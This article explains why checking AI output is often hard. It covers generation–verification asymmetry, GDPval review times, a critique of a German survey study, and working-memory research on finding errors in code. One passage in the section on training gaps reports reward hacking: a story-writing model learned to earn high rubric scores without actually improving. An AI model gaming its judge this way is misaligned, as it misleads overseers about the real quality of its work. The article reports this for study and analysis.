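# The verification problem in AI-assisted work: when checking AI output takes more than the user has

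## What does checking AI output involve, and is it not easier than doing the work?

The verification problem in AI-assisted work is the difficulty of finding out whether something an AI system made is correct and does what the user asked. Checking takes up a growing part of many jobs, because AI systems write reports, programs and analyses in minutes, but the person who asked for them still has to decide whether to use them.

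For example, the manager of a group of four clinics might ask an AI system whether to close one. A few minutes later, the manager has a forty-page analysis with patient numbers, travel times, a review of published research on clinic closures, a cost model and a recommendation to close the smallest site. The board meets the next day, and the manager has to approve the document before it goes out.

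Checking AI output partly involves verifying single statements, such as whether the smallest clinic really saw 11,400 patients last year, or whether a cited study exists and found what the analysis attributes to it. But a document can be accurate in every statement and still not meet the specification, meaning what an output must do or satisfy to count as correct. If the manager asked for the travel times of all patients and the analysis covers only those who drive, the answer is wrong even if each figure is accurate. The specification itself may also be wrong, and the manager cannot discover this by comparing the document with the request. Perhaps the board's real worry is the group's deficit, and shorter opening hours at all four sites would reduce it more than a closure would.

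Four terms from psychology and measurement help describe how well the manager can do this. Working memory is where a person holds and combines information during a task, and it has room for only a few items at once. Cognitive load is the demand a task places on working memory. Looking up one patient count carries a low load, while comparing the rent on page 12, the staffing assumption on page 25 and the savings on page 38 carries a high one. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that a checker recognises as wrong, so a manager who sees twenty flawed analyses and rejects fifteen has a catch rate of 75%. Someone who rejected everything would have a catch rate of 100%, so it is also necessary to know how many sound outputs the same person rejected. Calibration is how well a person's confidence matches how often they are right. A manager who feels 90% sure of each verdict but is right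 60% of the time is badly calibrated, and will sign things that a more doubtful colleague would pass to an accountant.

### The case that checking is easier

A reasonable argument against worrying much about verification is that checking is easier than doing the work. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) gives the standard illustration, a sudoku. Solving one can be slow, but checking a completed grid only means looking for repeated digits in nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) gives a more extreme example. If two 1,000-digit prime numbers are multiplied together, finding them from the product is practically impossible, but a computer can check a proposed answer in a split second with a single multiplication. The RSA encryption that protects much internet traffic relies on this difference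 and has not been broken. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, described recent rumours that it had been as false.

Computer scientists have a general form of this question. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. Every problem in P is also in NP. The P versus NP question is whether every problem in NP is also in P, so that whatever is quick to check is also quick to solve. Basu and Sabin report that most computer scientists believe the answer is no. Nobody had published a proof by late November 2026, though Anthropic and OpenAI had each proved a related algebraic conjecture by then. The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson,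 in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), put his confidence that P and NP differ at 96%.

The quick check is possible because the answer comes with a certificate, which is evidence that lets someone confirm the answer without repeating the search. The certificate is the pair of primes in the factoring problem and the filled-in grid in the sudoku.

Bob Carpenter applied the idea to chatbots in *Generate but verify*, a discussion on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog. The economist Gary Smith had argued that chatbots are useless because people who know the answer do not need to ask, and people who do not know it cannot trust the reply. Carpenter replied that he can never remember the exact commands for plotting data but can tell that they are right when he sees them, so a machine that guesses better than he does saves him the search. The alignment researcher Jan Leike made the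 same asymmetry a principle for supervising AI in his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. People miss many bugs when they read code unaided, but if a second AI system points to a possible bug, deciding whether it is real is much easier than finding it.

### The gap that AI training exploits

Language models show a similar asymmetry, which researchers call the generation-verification gap. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) describe how models tend to verify outputs more reliably than they generate them. A model may correctly confirm that Paris is the capital of France but give the wrong answer when asked to name the capital. The paper distinguishes this factual gap from a computational one, which goes back to P versus NP, and an aesthetic one, in which a judge can recognise excellent prose without being able to write it.

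*Mind the Gap* (2024) formally defined the idea for models that improve themselves, and Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) use a version in *Rubric Curriculum RL* that compares two averages. The first, *G*, is the average quality of a single answer from a model. The second, *V*, is the average quality of the answers chosen when the model writes *N* answers to the same request and picks the one it ranks highest. If *V* − *G* is greater than zero for some *N*, the model can pick better work than it typically produces. A developer can then reward the model for answers like the ones it prefers, and repeat. Motwani and colleagues did this with short stories, and human readers preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's in 70.5% of comparisons.

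The same experiments show the danger of relying on an imperfect check. When the researchers scored stories against a fixed list of criteria, the model's score rose steadily throughout training, but its win rate against the original model showed no consistent improvement. The model had learned to get high scores from the judge, which researchers call reward hacking. Human checkers have some reason to be wary, because this kind of training can produce work that looks better than it is.

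Training also affects which work needs a human checker. Jason Wei, an AI researcher, proposed in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* that the ease of training an AI system on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. If that is roughly right, AI improves fastest on tasks a computer can check, and people are left with the tasks that have no quick test.

### What the argument assumes

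The P versus NP comparison doesn't show that checking is easier in general, because NP includes only problems whose solutions are quick to check. Elsewhere in computer science, checking can be harder than doing the work. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no method can decide, for every program, whether it will stop.

A quick check can settle whether an answer is correct only if three conditions hold. The specification must be precise enough that "correct" has one meaning, the answer must come with a short proof that it is correct, and the checker must make no mistakes. The last condition is reasonable to assume for a computer multiplying two numbers, but not for a manager reading the 31st page of a document.

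The research review in the clinic analysis lacks all of them to some degree. "Summarise the research on clinic closures" leaves open which studies are relevant and how much a weak study should count. Each reference only points to another document rather than serving as a certificate, and confirming one sentence may mean reading a twenty-page article. Omissions are harder to check, because the manager would have to search the literature to confirm that the review left out no important study, and that search is a large part of the work of writing a review. Leike's example also doesn't address the difference between showing that a document contains an error and showing that it contains none. Pointing to an error is a short certificate that it exists, but there is no such certificate for the absence of errors, which is what the manager vouches for by signing.

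Small chances of missing an error also add up. Suppose five of the review's references are wrong and the manager has a 90% chance of catching each one, independently of the rest. The chance of catching all five is 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

The recommendation itself is harder to check. Whether closing the smallest clinic is right depends on whether its patients will travel to the other sites and whether its nurses will stay, and nobody can look that up. Wei gives the comparable example of a diet of bison and broccoli, which anyone can propose in a second but which would take years to test on a population. The manager can check the inputs and the reasoning, but nothing yet exists that could confirm the conclusion. There is also no agreed specification of a good recommendation, since two board members may weigh an hour's bus journey against £200,000 a year quite differently.

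Carpenter's point about plotting commands still holds, because the chart either appears as he wanted it or does not. Readers who commented on *Generate but verify* described a similar difference between tasks. One needs half an hour to write a complicated database query. An AI system produces a well-structured one at once, and although it is usually wrong, the reader spots the mistakes quickly. Another finds verifying the statements in reasonable-sounding text much more work than writing such text. These are anecdotes, but the second reader also pointed out that writing is hard because the writer has to make sure the text is correct. A writer who does the job properly has therefore already done much of the checking, and comparisons of writing and checking often fail to count this as part of writing.

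### Three comparisons that people confuse

"Checking is harder than doing" can mean at least three things, and people often take evidence for one as evidence for another. The best figures for telling them apart come from *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of AI models on real professional tasks. The test covers 44 occupations, and the timings come from a subset of 220 tasks, such as preparing financial forecasts, legal documents and engineering designs.

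The first possible meaning compares the time a person takes to check with the time a machine takes to generate. OpenAI's GPT-5 needed about four and a half minutes to complete a GDPval task, and an expert needed 109 minutes on average to review a result, roughly 24 times as long. This matters when planning a workflow because the reviewer becomes the bottleneck. However, the ratio does not show that checking is hard, since a machine ten times faster would make the ratio ten times larger without changing the reviewer's task.

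Of the three comparisons, only the one between a person checking work and the same person doing it yields the strict claim that checking is harder than producing. GDPval counts against that claim, since experts took 404 minutes on average to do a task and reviewing took 27% of that time.

The 27% compares two times that were measured differently. Experts reported the 404 minutes themselves and other reviewers in the same occupation corrected them, while software logged the 109 minutes as people graded. The graders were also asked to rank two or more unlabelled pieces of work, not to certify any of them. Ranking may take longer than reading one piece, but it demands less than finding every fault in it. Two graders agreed 71% of the time. Nobody measured how many errors they overlooked, and Lijo (2026) points out in *Counting the Bandages* that GDPval's calculations treat the review as perfect.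 The tasks were also unusually clear. Experts rated 89% of them as well specified, and the benchmark supplied context that people in ordinary jobs often have to work out for themselves. The figure therefore reflects how long experts take to judge well-defined work. Even so, a more thorough review would have to take nearly four times as long as this grading before it took longer than doing the work.

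Cheap review does not guarantee that the whole arrangement saves time, because a reviewer who rejects a draft has to pay for the review and then do the task anyway. Patwardhan and colleagues write the expected time as

model time + review time + (1 − *w*) × time to do the task,

where *w* is the share of drafts good enough to keep. With GDPval's averages this comes to less than 404 minutes only if *w* is above about 28%. They counted a draft as good enough when graders preferred it to the human expert's version. The older GPT-4o managed that in 12.5% of cases, and an expert who tried it first would have ended up slower than one who worked alone. GPT-5 managed 39%, for a speedup of 1.12 times. That requirement is severe, since many losing drafts were usable, and later models do better. But Lijo calculates that even if every draft needed no repair at all, an expert who reviews each one could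 work at most about 3.6 times faster than before, because the review time remains.

An average of 27% is also consistent with the strict claim being true for some tasks. Wei lists some that take about as long to check as to do, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, and some that take longer to check, such as writing an essay full of factual statements. A sum has one right answer, so a checker who knows no shortcut can redo it and compare, and checking need never take much longer than doing. An essay or a research review has many acceptable versions, so if the manager wrote a second review of clinic closures and it differed from the first, that would not show which one was wrong. The checker has to follow someone else's choices through sources that the checker did not pick, and this can take longer than writing from sources one already knows.

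Most complaints about overload are instead about checks that require more time or expertise than the person has. GDPval's reviewers worked in the occupation whose tasks they judged, and they had the time they needed. The manager knows the clinics well but has only one evening and has never read a health-economics paper. Checking the analysis may well be four times easier than writing it and still be more than the manager can do. People also use AI for work they could not have done themselves, and even if checking that work is easier than doing it, they may not be able to check it.

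### When is a check finished?

Checking can be difficult even for someone with enough time and knowledge. Karen Feigh, a cognitive engineer at Georgia Tech, described this difficulty in *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), an opinion article republished by the Kansas Press Association. People who make something generally know when it is done, or at least good enough for its purpose. But a checker does not know whether there is an error, where it might be or what form it might take, and so has to decide what to examine, how to examine it and when to stop.

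In an example from Lijo, two analysts receive the same AI draft of a one-page brief, which uses figures from three companies' filings and would take ninety minutes to write by hand. One analyst compares the draft with the filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads it, likes it and finishes in six minutes. Nothing in the draft showed the second analyst that the check was incomplete.

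Lijo borrows a simple model from search theory to state the stopping problem precisely. If a fault is present and takes κ minutes to find on average, the chance of having found it after *t* minutes of steady checking is 1 − e^(−*t*/κ). With κ at five minutes, the chance is 63% after five minutes, 86% after ten and 95% after fifteen. It keeps rising but never reaches 100%. Real documents do not follow the curve exactly (a nine-line table runs out of lines to check), but the model describes checking a long analysis fairly well. Each further minute adds less to the chance of finding the fault than the one before, and where to stop depends on how common the checker believes errors are and how serious a missed one would be.

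Feigh uses the term "verification burden" for the total effort that checking takes, and traces it to a mismatch that the engineer David Woods described in 1985, in which the automation has practical authority over the work but the human remains responsible for it. An AI system makes this mismatch harder to manage because its good and bad work sound equally confident, which gives the checker few clues about where to look. The checker also starts out knowing less about the material than someone who had produced it. Feigh cites a meta-analysis of 86 studies in which people remembered what they had produced far better than what they had only read.

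Besides this mental effort, checking takes time, since finding an error starts a new round of correcting and rechecking. If the manager finds that the patient count for the smallest clinic is wrong, the cost model and the recommendation need to be checked again. Checking also wears on motivation, because an hour of it may show only that nothing seemed wrong, while writing produces visible progress. Feigh notes that people gradually become less vigilant when a system usually performs well. She does not claim that checking always cancels out the time AI saves, and the studies she draws on would not support that claim.

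## Which study named the verification bottleneck, and what did it measure?

A research group at the Deggendorf Institute of Technology in Germany, led by Matthias Hümmer (who also publishes as Huemmer), named the verification bottleneck. Between January and July 2025, the group ran three rounds of a survey on how people solve problems with AI, each including four mathematical problems. Huemmer, Shyiramunda and colleagues (2025) reported the third round in *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving*. They concluded that the main limit on reliable work with AI is now validating solutions, not generating them, and called validation "a burden that often exceeds the user's available mental resources or domain expertise".

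In January 2026 the group combined all three rounds and stated the claim more cautiously. It wrote that checking complex AI solutions "appears" to demand more mental resources than people have, and suggested that the limited capacity of working memory is the reason. This is a plausible explanation of what the clinic manager faces on page 31, but the study did not test it.

### Three surveys and four problems

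*Exploring Artificial Intelligence and Culture* (Hümmer, Shyiramunda and Cummings-Koether, 2025) describes the study's design, in which everyone would get the same questionnaire in each wave, with about eight weeks between waves. The first wave had 21 participants, the second 36 and the third 23. People could join late, skip a wave or drop out. Students made up 43% of the first wave and 61% of the third, and the share of women rose from 33% in the second wave to 61% in the third. Differences between waves may therefore reflect these shifts in who answered rather than changes in individual participants.

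All 23 participants in the third wave used ChatGPT, and 22 used AI every day. When asked how they approach a difficult or complex problem, nine chose the same sequence: think, search the internet, ask ChatGPT, then work further on the result.

The four problems were meant to get steadily harder. The first was "What is 20% of 150?" The second was to determine whether a triangle has a right angle, which can be done with the Pythagorean theorem. The third was to find a probability after two draws, where the first draw changes the odds for the second.

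The last problem was a linear programme, which asks for the best plan under several limits. The plan could include at most 100 units of products A and B combined, and B could not exceed A by more than 20 units. The solutions that Huemmer and colleagues report imply a profit of 50 per unit of A and 30 per unit of B. The best plan is therefore 100 units of A and none of B, which earns 5,000. Many participants instead gave 80 units of A and 20 of B, which earns 4,600.

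### The two gaps

The group asked participants whether they thought the solution was correct and whether they could prove it. From the answers it calculated two differences. The belief-performance gap is the share of people who think the solution is correct minus the share of answers that are correct. The proof-belief gap is the share who think they can prove the solution correct minus the share who think it is correct. For the linear programme in the third wave, these are

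93.8% − 47.8% = 46.0 percentage points, and

80.0% − 93.8% = −13.8 percentage points.

A positive belief-performance gap means the group as a whole was overconfident. A negative proof-belief gap means more people believed the answer than thought they could prove it. The third-wave figures for all four problems follow.

| Problem | Correct answers | Accuracy | Think it is correct | Think they can prove it | Belief-performance gap | Proof-belief gap |
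|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of 150 | 20 of 21 | 95.2% | 100.0% | 90.9% | +4.8 | −9.1 |
| Right triangle | 17 of 21 | 81.0% | 93.8% | 81.0% | +12.8 | −12.8 |
| Two-draw probability | 12 of 18 | 66.7% | 88.2% | 71.4% | +21.5 | −16.8 |
| Linear programme | 11 of 23 | 47.8% | 93.8% | 80.0% | +46.0 | −13.8 |

The belief-performance gap is more informative than the proof-belief gap. It widens with each problem because accuracy falls by half while belief hardly changes. The proof-belief gap is harder to interpret because it isn't necessarily a mistake to believe something you can't prove. Most people trust a calculator's square roots without being able to derive them. No one had to produce a proof either, so the 80.0% measures only how many people thought they could.

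The original papers also contain other numbers for these gaps. Huemmer and colleagues count 11 correct answers out of 23 for the last problem, the linear programme, but a later summary table in the same report gives 13.0%, which would be three out of 23. That table puts the gap at 80.8 points, as does the abstract. The January 2026 version uses 47.8% and 46.0 points in the text but still has 13.0% and 80.8 points in the summary table. The 47.8% figure is much better supported, because the reported total of 60 correct answers out of 83 adds up only if 11 people solved the linear programme.

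The abstract of the January version gives yet another figure, 34.6 points, next to accuracy results from the third wave. That figure comes from the second wave, when accuracy on the linear programme was 46.7%. The group reported that wave in a paper also titled *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving*. There are smaller errors too, such as the third-wave gap for the right triangle, which the combined summary table gives as −21.8 points although its own figures yield +12.8.

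### Who answered which question?

The 46-point gap also compares the confidence of one group with the performance of a larger one. Huemmer and colleagues calculated belief and proof only among people who had consulted ChatGPT on the problem, but accuracy among everyone who attempted it. The gap therefore overstates the ChatGPT users' overconfidence if they did better than the rest, and understates it if they did worse.

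The published percentages do not fit even this description. In the third wave, 63.6% of 22 people, or 14, said they had asked ChatGPT about the linear programme. But in a sample of 23, the 93.8% reported for the belief question can only be 15 out of 16, so at least two people who had not reported asking ChatGPT must have answered it. The mismatch is plainer for the first problem, finding 20% of 150. One person asked ChatGPT for the answer, yet 90.9% thought they could prove it, which cannot be a share of one person. In the first wave nobody asked ChatGPT about that problem, but the results still list 80.0% as thinking the solution was correct.

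The proof question seems to have had more respondents than the belief question. For the linear programme, the 80.0% who claimed they could prove the answer could be 12 out of 15 people or 16 out of 20. If it was 16 out of 20, more people claimed they could prove the answer than said they believed it (15), and the negative proof-belief gap comes only from the different denominators. The group offers its data on request, and the individual responses would show which count is correct.

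The accuracy figures also describe the answers people submitted, not what ChatGPT told them. Someone who submitted 80 units of A and 20 of B may have copied a wrong output, misread a correct one or worked without AI. The results do not separate these cases or report how often ChatGPT was wrong, so we cannot calculate what share of its errors people caught, which is the figure most needed to support a claim that verification failed. The group acknowledges that it did not test verification independently, and suggests that future studies give people AI solutions with deliberate errors and record whether they notice.

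### Does the evidence point to working memory?

The group inferred cognitive overload from the pattern of accuracy and confidence, but several other explanations fit that pattern. It did not measure cognitive load, although other researchers have measured it directly.

Accuracy fell from 95.2% to 47.8% across the four problems, and the simplest explanation is that the researchers had chosen them to be increasingly difficult. Accuracy would probably have fallen among people working with pencil and paper too. The study had no comparison group without AI, so it couldn't show whether checking ChatGPT's answers added to the difficulty. The researchers acknowledge this in their combined analysis, where they list other possible causes, such as weaker problem-solvers turning to AI more often.

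Participants' ratings of their own abilities also fit poorly with the overload account. Huemmer and colleagues asked whether people could determine the answers to simple, difficult and complex problems on their own, and whether they could verify them. If complexity made checking especially hard, the gap between the two abilities should widen as problems get harder. For simple problems, all 23 people said they could determine the answer and 19 of 22 said they could verify it. For difficult problems the counts were 16 and 15 out of 22, and for complex problems 14 and 13. Fewer people said they could do either as problems got harder, but the gap did not widen.

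Confidence in checking did not consistently fall over time either. Between the first and third waves, the share of people who said they could verify answers to complex problems in general fell from 65.0% to 59.1%, and the group emphasises this decline. But the share who thought they could prove the answer to an actual problem, the linear programme, rose from 66.7% to 80.0%. An overloaded person might not notice the overload, so rising confidence does not rule it out, but the confidence figures cannot serve as evidence for it.

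The linear programme suggests another explanation, which is that people may not have known how to test a plan. To test the popular answer of 80 and 20, a person only has to ask what happens if one unit of B becomes a unit of A. Profit rises by 20, the total stays at 100 and the limit on B still holds, so the popular answer cannot be the best plan. Comparing these few numbers takes little working memory, but the person has to know that trying a swap is a good test. Huemmer and colleagues also mention missing skills, including turning verbal limits into inequalities and testing extreme plans. They suggest that many people treated the limit on B as an exact requirement, but that mistake would have led to 40 units of A and 60 of B. Their other suggestion, that people preferred to keep both products in the plan, fits the popular answer better.

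The group's evidence on how people check is also thin. Nobody in any wave chose the "iterative refinement" option, and in its combined analysis, the group treats this as a sign that participants did not monitor their work. But the option described only repeated rounds of asking ChatGPT and rephrasing, with no outside source. Some participants in the third wave described, in their own words, the monitoring that the group says was missing. One asked ChatGPT, checked the answer on Google and perhaps rephrased the question, and another listed a check after each of two rounds with ChatGPT. These are self-reported habits, and nobody observed whether the checks worked.

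### How much can 23 people show?

The design described by Hümmer and colleagues included significance tests, with comparisons between waves and corrections for testing many differences at once. The group did not run these tests for the third wave, which it treated as a pilot and reported only with descriptive statistics. This was reasonable with so few people, but it leaves readers to judge which differences are large enough to take seriously.

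On the linear programme, 10 of 20 people answered correctly in the first wave, 7 of 15 in the second and 11 of 23 in the third. The group describes this as a deterioration, but one more correct answer in the third wave would have made it an improvement on the first. Even if the 23 people in the third wave had been a random sample, their 47.8% accuracy would be compatible with a true rate between about 29% and 67%, and they were a convenience sample.

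The rise in belief is larger. In the first wave, 63.6% thought the solution to the linear programme was correct, which works out to seven out of 11 people, compared with 15 out of 16 in the third. If the two waves had no one in common and nothing had really changed, chance would produce a difference at least this large about one time in eight. Growing overconfidence with experience is therefore a reasonable hypothesis to test in a larger study that follows the same people.

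The group began writing of a "verification crisis" after its first 21 participants, in an earlier paper with the same title, *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving*. After the second wave, it announced plans to add verification aids, training in how far to trust AI, and tasks that required proof. These could have tested a remedy in the third wave, but Huemmer and colleagues report no such additions and list experiments of this kind as future work. The group repeated its observation in the later waves without isolating the cause.

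### What survives the mismatched groups

There is still evidence of overconfidence on the linear programme despite these problems, because all 23 people in the third wave submitted an answer to it, so the 16 who answered the belief question must have done so too. Only 11 of the 23 were right, so at least four of the 15 who thought the solution was correct had submitted a wrong one. Accuracy among the 16 was between 25% (if all seven of the others were right) and 69% (if all seven were wrong). The gap between their belief and their performance was therefore between 25 and 69 percentage points, assuming they were judging the answer they submitted.

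The same reasoning applies to proof. If 16 out of 20 people thought they could prove their answer, at least five of them had a wrong answer. If it was 12 out of 15, at least one did. The participants used AI regularly, and the problem was short, with a single correct answer that they could test with one swap.

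## Why does checking strain working memory?

The Deggendorf group attributed checking failures to working memory but did not measure it. Psychologists have measured how much working memory can hold, and software researchers have tested whether people with more of it find more errors. Their results support part of the group's explanation.

### How much a person can hold

In 2001 the psychologist Nelson Cowan estimated that adults can hold about four items in working memory, with most people between three and five. The better-known figure of seven came largely from tasks in which people could repeat the items to themselves or group them. Someone who recognizes the digits 1, 9, 4 and 5 as the year the Second World War ended has only one item to remember. Cowan therefore relied on experiments that made repeating and grouping difficult.

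In one common design, people see several coloured squares for a fraction of a second. About a second later, they have to say whether one of the squares has changed colour. They are nearly always right with three squares or fewer and get worse as the number rises. Cowan estimated how many squares a person remembers with the formula

*k* = *N* × (*h* + *c* − 1),

where *N* is the number of squares, *h* is the share of changes the person notices, and *c* is the share of unchanged squares the person correctly calls unchanged. For someone who only guesses, *h* and *c* add up to 1, so the formula gives zero. Someone who sees eight squares, notices 70% of the changes and is right about 80% of the unchanged squares remembers about 8 × 0.5, or four.

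People can still check a document with more than four facts in it. What counts as one item depends on the person. An accountant may think of a lease as a single item, while the clinic manager has to remember its rent, length and break clause separately. But working memory is small enough that ordinary work can exceed its capacity.

### Facts that a checker must hold together

Whether a document exceeds this capacity depends mostly on how its facts relate to each other. This idea is central to cognitive load theory, which the psychologist John Sweller began developing in the 1980s to explain why some material is hard to learn. The theory calls it element interactivity, meaning how many pieces of information a person must hold in mind together because each affects the others. A list of 200 foreign words has low element interactivity because a learner can study each word separately. A short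 equation has higher element interactivity because changing one term changes what the others have to be. The list takes longer to learn, but the equation demands more of working memory at any moment. Poor presentation can add to the load, for example when a diagram and its labels are on different pages.

Sweller's theory is about learning, but the same distinction explains why the savings in the clinic analysis are harder to check than a single patient count. The number of possible conflicts also grows faster than the document. Ten assumptions form 45 pairs, and twenty form 190. The assumptions in most pairs are unrelated, but the manager has to understand the document quite well to know which pairs to ignore.

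### An error that is in no single file

A delocalised defect is an error that people can see only by comparing separate parts of a work. Suppose an online shop asks an AI system to add a 10% discount, and the resulting change involves three files. The table follows a $12.50 item.

| File | What the code does | Result | Why it looks right alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices | Stores the price in cents | 1250 | Whole numbers avoid small calculation errors |
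| Discount | Takes off 10% and divides by 100 | 11.25 | Dividing by 100 turns cents into dollars |
| Total | Rounds each price to a whole number, then adds them up | 11 | Nobody can pay a fraction of a cent |

The discounted item should cost $11.25, so a customer who buys four should pay $45. The shop charges $44.

To see the error, a reader has to know that prices start in cents, that the discount file converts them to dollars, that the total file rounds to whole numbers, and that it rounds before adding. The timing matters because rounding after adding would give the correct $45 here, and a test with these prices would pass. The reader also has to remember that the shop must charge the exact amount to the cent. These five facts come from three files and the specification. None is difficult to understand, but five is already more than Cowan's estimate, and the reader may also be thinking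 about sales tax.

The reader can make this easier by combining facts. Once they know that prices are in dollars when they reach the total file, they can forget the cents and the division by 100. Writing down the units would also help. But both require the reader to suspect that the units matter, and nothing in the files suggests a problem.

A programmer who writes the three files usually learns these facts one at a time. The programmer chooses to store prices in cents, remembers that when writing the discount, and knows what the discount produces when writing the total. Each decision adds to the programmer's existing model of the program. The checker receives all the decisions at once and has to rebuild that model from the finished code, including choices the code doesn't state. For example, the total file doesn't mention which unit it expects, and the checker can work it out only by asking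 why the code rounds a price to a whole number.

People don't always understand what they make. A human programmer could also have forgotten about the units, and authors often miss their own mistakes because they read what they meant to write. Someone reviewing a colleague's code can still ask the colleague about it, because the colleague has a mental model of the code. If an AI system wrote the code, the reviewer can ask the system to explain it, but then has to check the explanation too.

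### Do people with more working memory find more errors?

If this account is right, people with more working memory should be better at finding delocalised defects, and their advantage should be smaller for defects that are visible in one place. *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance* (Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, 2019) tested this with software developers, who reviewed one small and two large changes to a text editor that none of them had worked on. The researchers planted defects in the code, bringing the total across the three changes to 22, of which six were delocalised.

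One of the six errors was in the small change. A function that moves a table column expected the column's old position first and its new position second, but the call passed them in the opposite order. The call looks fine until the reader compares it with the function's definition.

Fifty people, most of them professional developers, finished all three reviews, and 45 of them also took a working memory test. They had to remember series of three to seven letters while solving an arithmetic problem after each letter. They got a point for each letter they remembered correctly, up to 50.

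Baum and colleagues correlated these scores with the number of errors each person found, on a scale from −1 to 1 where zero means no relationship. The correlation was 0.24 for delocalised defects, which the researchers call a moderate association, and −0.01 for the others. A correlation of 0.24 means that, among pairs of reviewers who differed in both their memory scores and the number of delocalised defects they found, the one with the better memory found more in at least 62% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Some people with high scores found few delocalised defects, but hardly anyone with a low score found many.

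Review time correlated more strongly with finding delocalised defects (0.44). In a model that also included review time, reviewing practice and whether people took part at a company or online, people who scored ten points higher on the memory test found about 0.9 more of the six delocalised defects. Baum and colleagues chose the factors in this model by how well they fitted the same data, which tends to make a model look better than it is.

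Delocalised defects also seem to have been harder to find in general. Judging by the published averages, reviewers caught about 27% of them in the two large changes, compared with 38% of the other errors. The errors differed in other ways too, so this comparison is only suggestive.

### Large changes and the limits of the overload account

Reviewers found 59% of the errors in the small change but only 35% in the large ones. The errors differed between changes, so Baum and colleagues also compared errors of one type, in which the code passes two values to a function in the wrong order. In the small change, reviewers saw 31 lines of code, and 38 of 50 (76%) noticed the swap. In one of the large changes, they saw 490 lines with two such swaps, and 32% to 40% noticed each one, depending on the swap and when they reviewed the change. This is fairly strong evidence that people miss more in large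 changes, and splitting changes up is a common remedy.

Reviewers' drop in performance on large changes is weaker evidence that working memory is the reason. If large changes overloaded working memory, performance should have dropped most among reviewers with lower memory scores. Baum and colleagues looked for this pattern but did not find it, though a sample of 45 people could easily miss a modest difference. They also considered that reviewers may have put too little effort into the large changes. Reviewers spent an average of 30 minutes on the first large change but only 21 on the second, which suggests that tiredness or boredom affected how they worked.

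The experiment also couldn't show that greater working memory capacity causes better reviewing, because the researchers could measure people's capacity but not change it. Working memory is closely related to general intelligence, which may explain some of the association. Another 37 people gave up during the large reviews, and on average they had done worse on the small one, so the results may leave out many of those who struggled most. Participants also reviewed human-written code from a program they didn't know, with far more errors than usual. The results support the idea that finding delocalised defects demands working memory, but they do not show how often this is the main reason reviewers of AI output miss something.

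### Does AI add to the load or reduce it?

Four studies from 2026 examined how people work with AI, or with code they believed came from AI. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, White, Rose and colleagues (2026) had 20 computer science students read six short pieces of Java code. The students could use Google's Gemini for three of the pieces. A small motor on each student's arm or shoulder vibrated every three to five seconds, and the student pressed a button each time they felt it. People respond more slowly when their main task takes up more of their attention, so the delay is a measure of cognitive load.

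The students responded 11.2% more slowly in the tasks with AI. They were 12.7% slower while reading the code and still 6.9% slower during the quiz afterward, when they could no longer use Gemini. The researchers excluded the times when students were typing, because the button was on a finger and typing alone could have delayed the response.

White and colleagues argue that AI gave the students a second task. Besides understanding the code, they had to ask questions, read the replies and compare them with their own understanding. The results for code of different lengths fit this explanation. The slowdown was about the same for 30-line pieces (8.9%) as for 70-line pieces (9.5%), so it seems to come from using the AI rather than from the complexity of the code. It was 15.2% for medium-length pieces, but that was because students without AI responded unusually quickly.

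The extra load did not lead to better understanding. Students averaged 3.22 out of 4 on the quiz with AI and 3.23 without it, although they got full marks on about half of the tasks, which left little room for improvement. Gemini ran on a separate screen, and half of the students rarely or never used language models, so experienced users with a built-in assistant might have less extra load. Gemini only explained code that the researchers had written, so the students had to check its explanations but not whether a program written by AI was correct.

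Burelli, Calefato and colleagues (2026), in *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception*, found signs of lower mental load when AI helped write code. They gave 60 students in Italy and Denmark two 20-minute programming tasks, one with ChatGPT and one without, and recorded their brain waves with electrodes on the scalp. Theta waves tend to get stronger and alpha waves weaker as a task becomes more demanding, so the researchers used the ratio of theta to alpha to measure load. In the first task, the ratio was lower with AI, which they interpreted as less engagement of working memory.

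The difference was small, however. AI use explained about 4% of the variation in the ratio during the first task, and there was no clear difference in the second. The first-task result also compares different students, since each began either with ChatGPT or without it. Students blinked more with AI in the second task, and Burelli and colleagues treat this as another sign of lower load because people tend to blink less during demanding reading. But students using ChatGPT were also looking at different things on the screen. Heart activity and skin conductance, recorded only in Italy, did not differ between the two conditions.

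These findings are compatible with those of White and colleagues. White's students had to read the same code with or without AI, so using Gemini added to what they had to process. Burelli's students could have ChatGPT write some of their code, and the time they saved may have outweighed the work of checking it. An earlier study by Mozannar and colleagues, which Burelli and colleagues cite, found that programmers spent about 22% of their time verifying AI suggestions. If Burelli's students divided their time similarly, most of each recording covers other activities. A low load could also mean that students accepted ChatGPT's code without examining it closely.

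### When work feels easier than it is

In White's experiment, the test with the vibrating motor showed an extra load that the students did not report. Neither of the two questionnaires they filled in after each task showed a significant difference between working with AI and working without it. With only 20 students, this does not prove that the tasks felt equally hard. The students also gave their ratings after the quiz, so they were partly rating work done without AI.

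Professional developers reported a higher cognitive load on tasks where they used AI. *Beyond Productivity* (Brandebusemeyer, Schimmer and colleagues, 2026) followed 21 developers at the software company SAP for four days in 2025. For each of 382 tasks, the developers recorded how long it took, whether they had used AI, and their cognitive load on a seven-point scale. They rated tasks with AI about one point higher than tasks without it, after the researchers accounted for the type and length of the task. An extra hour of work added about 0.4 points, and development work scored 1.4 points higher than activities that were neither development nor collaboration.

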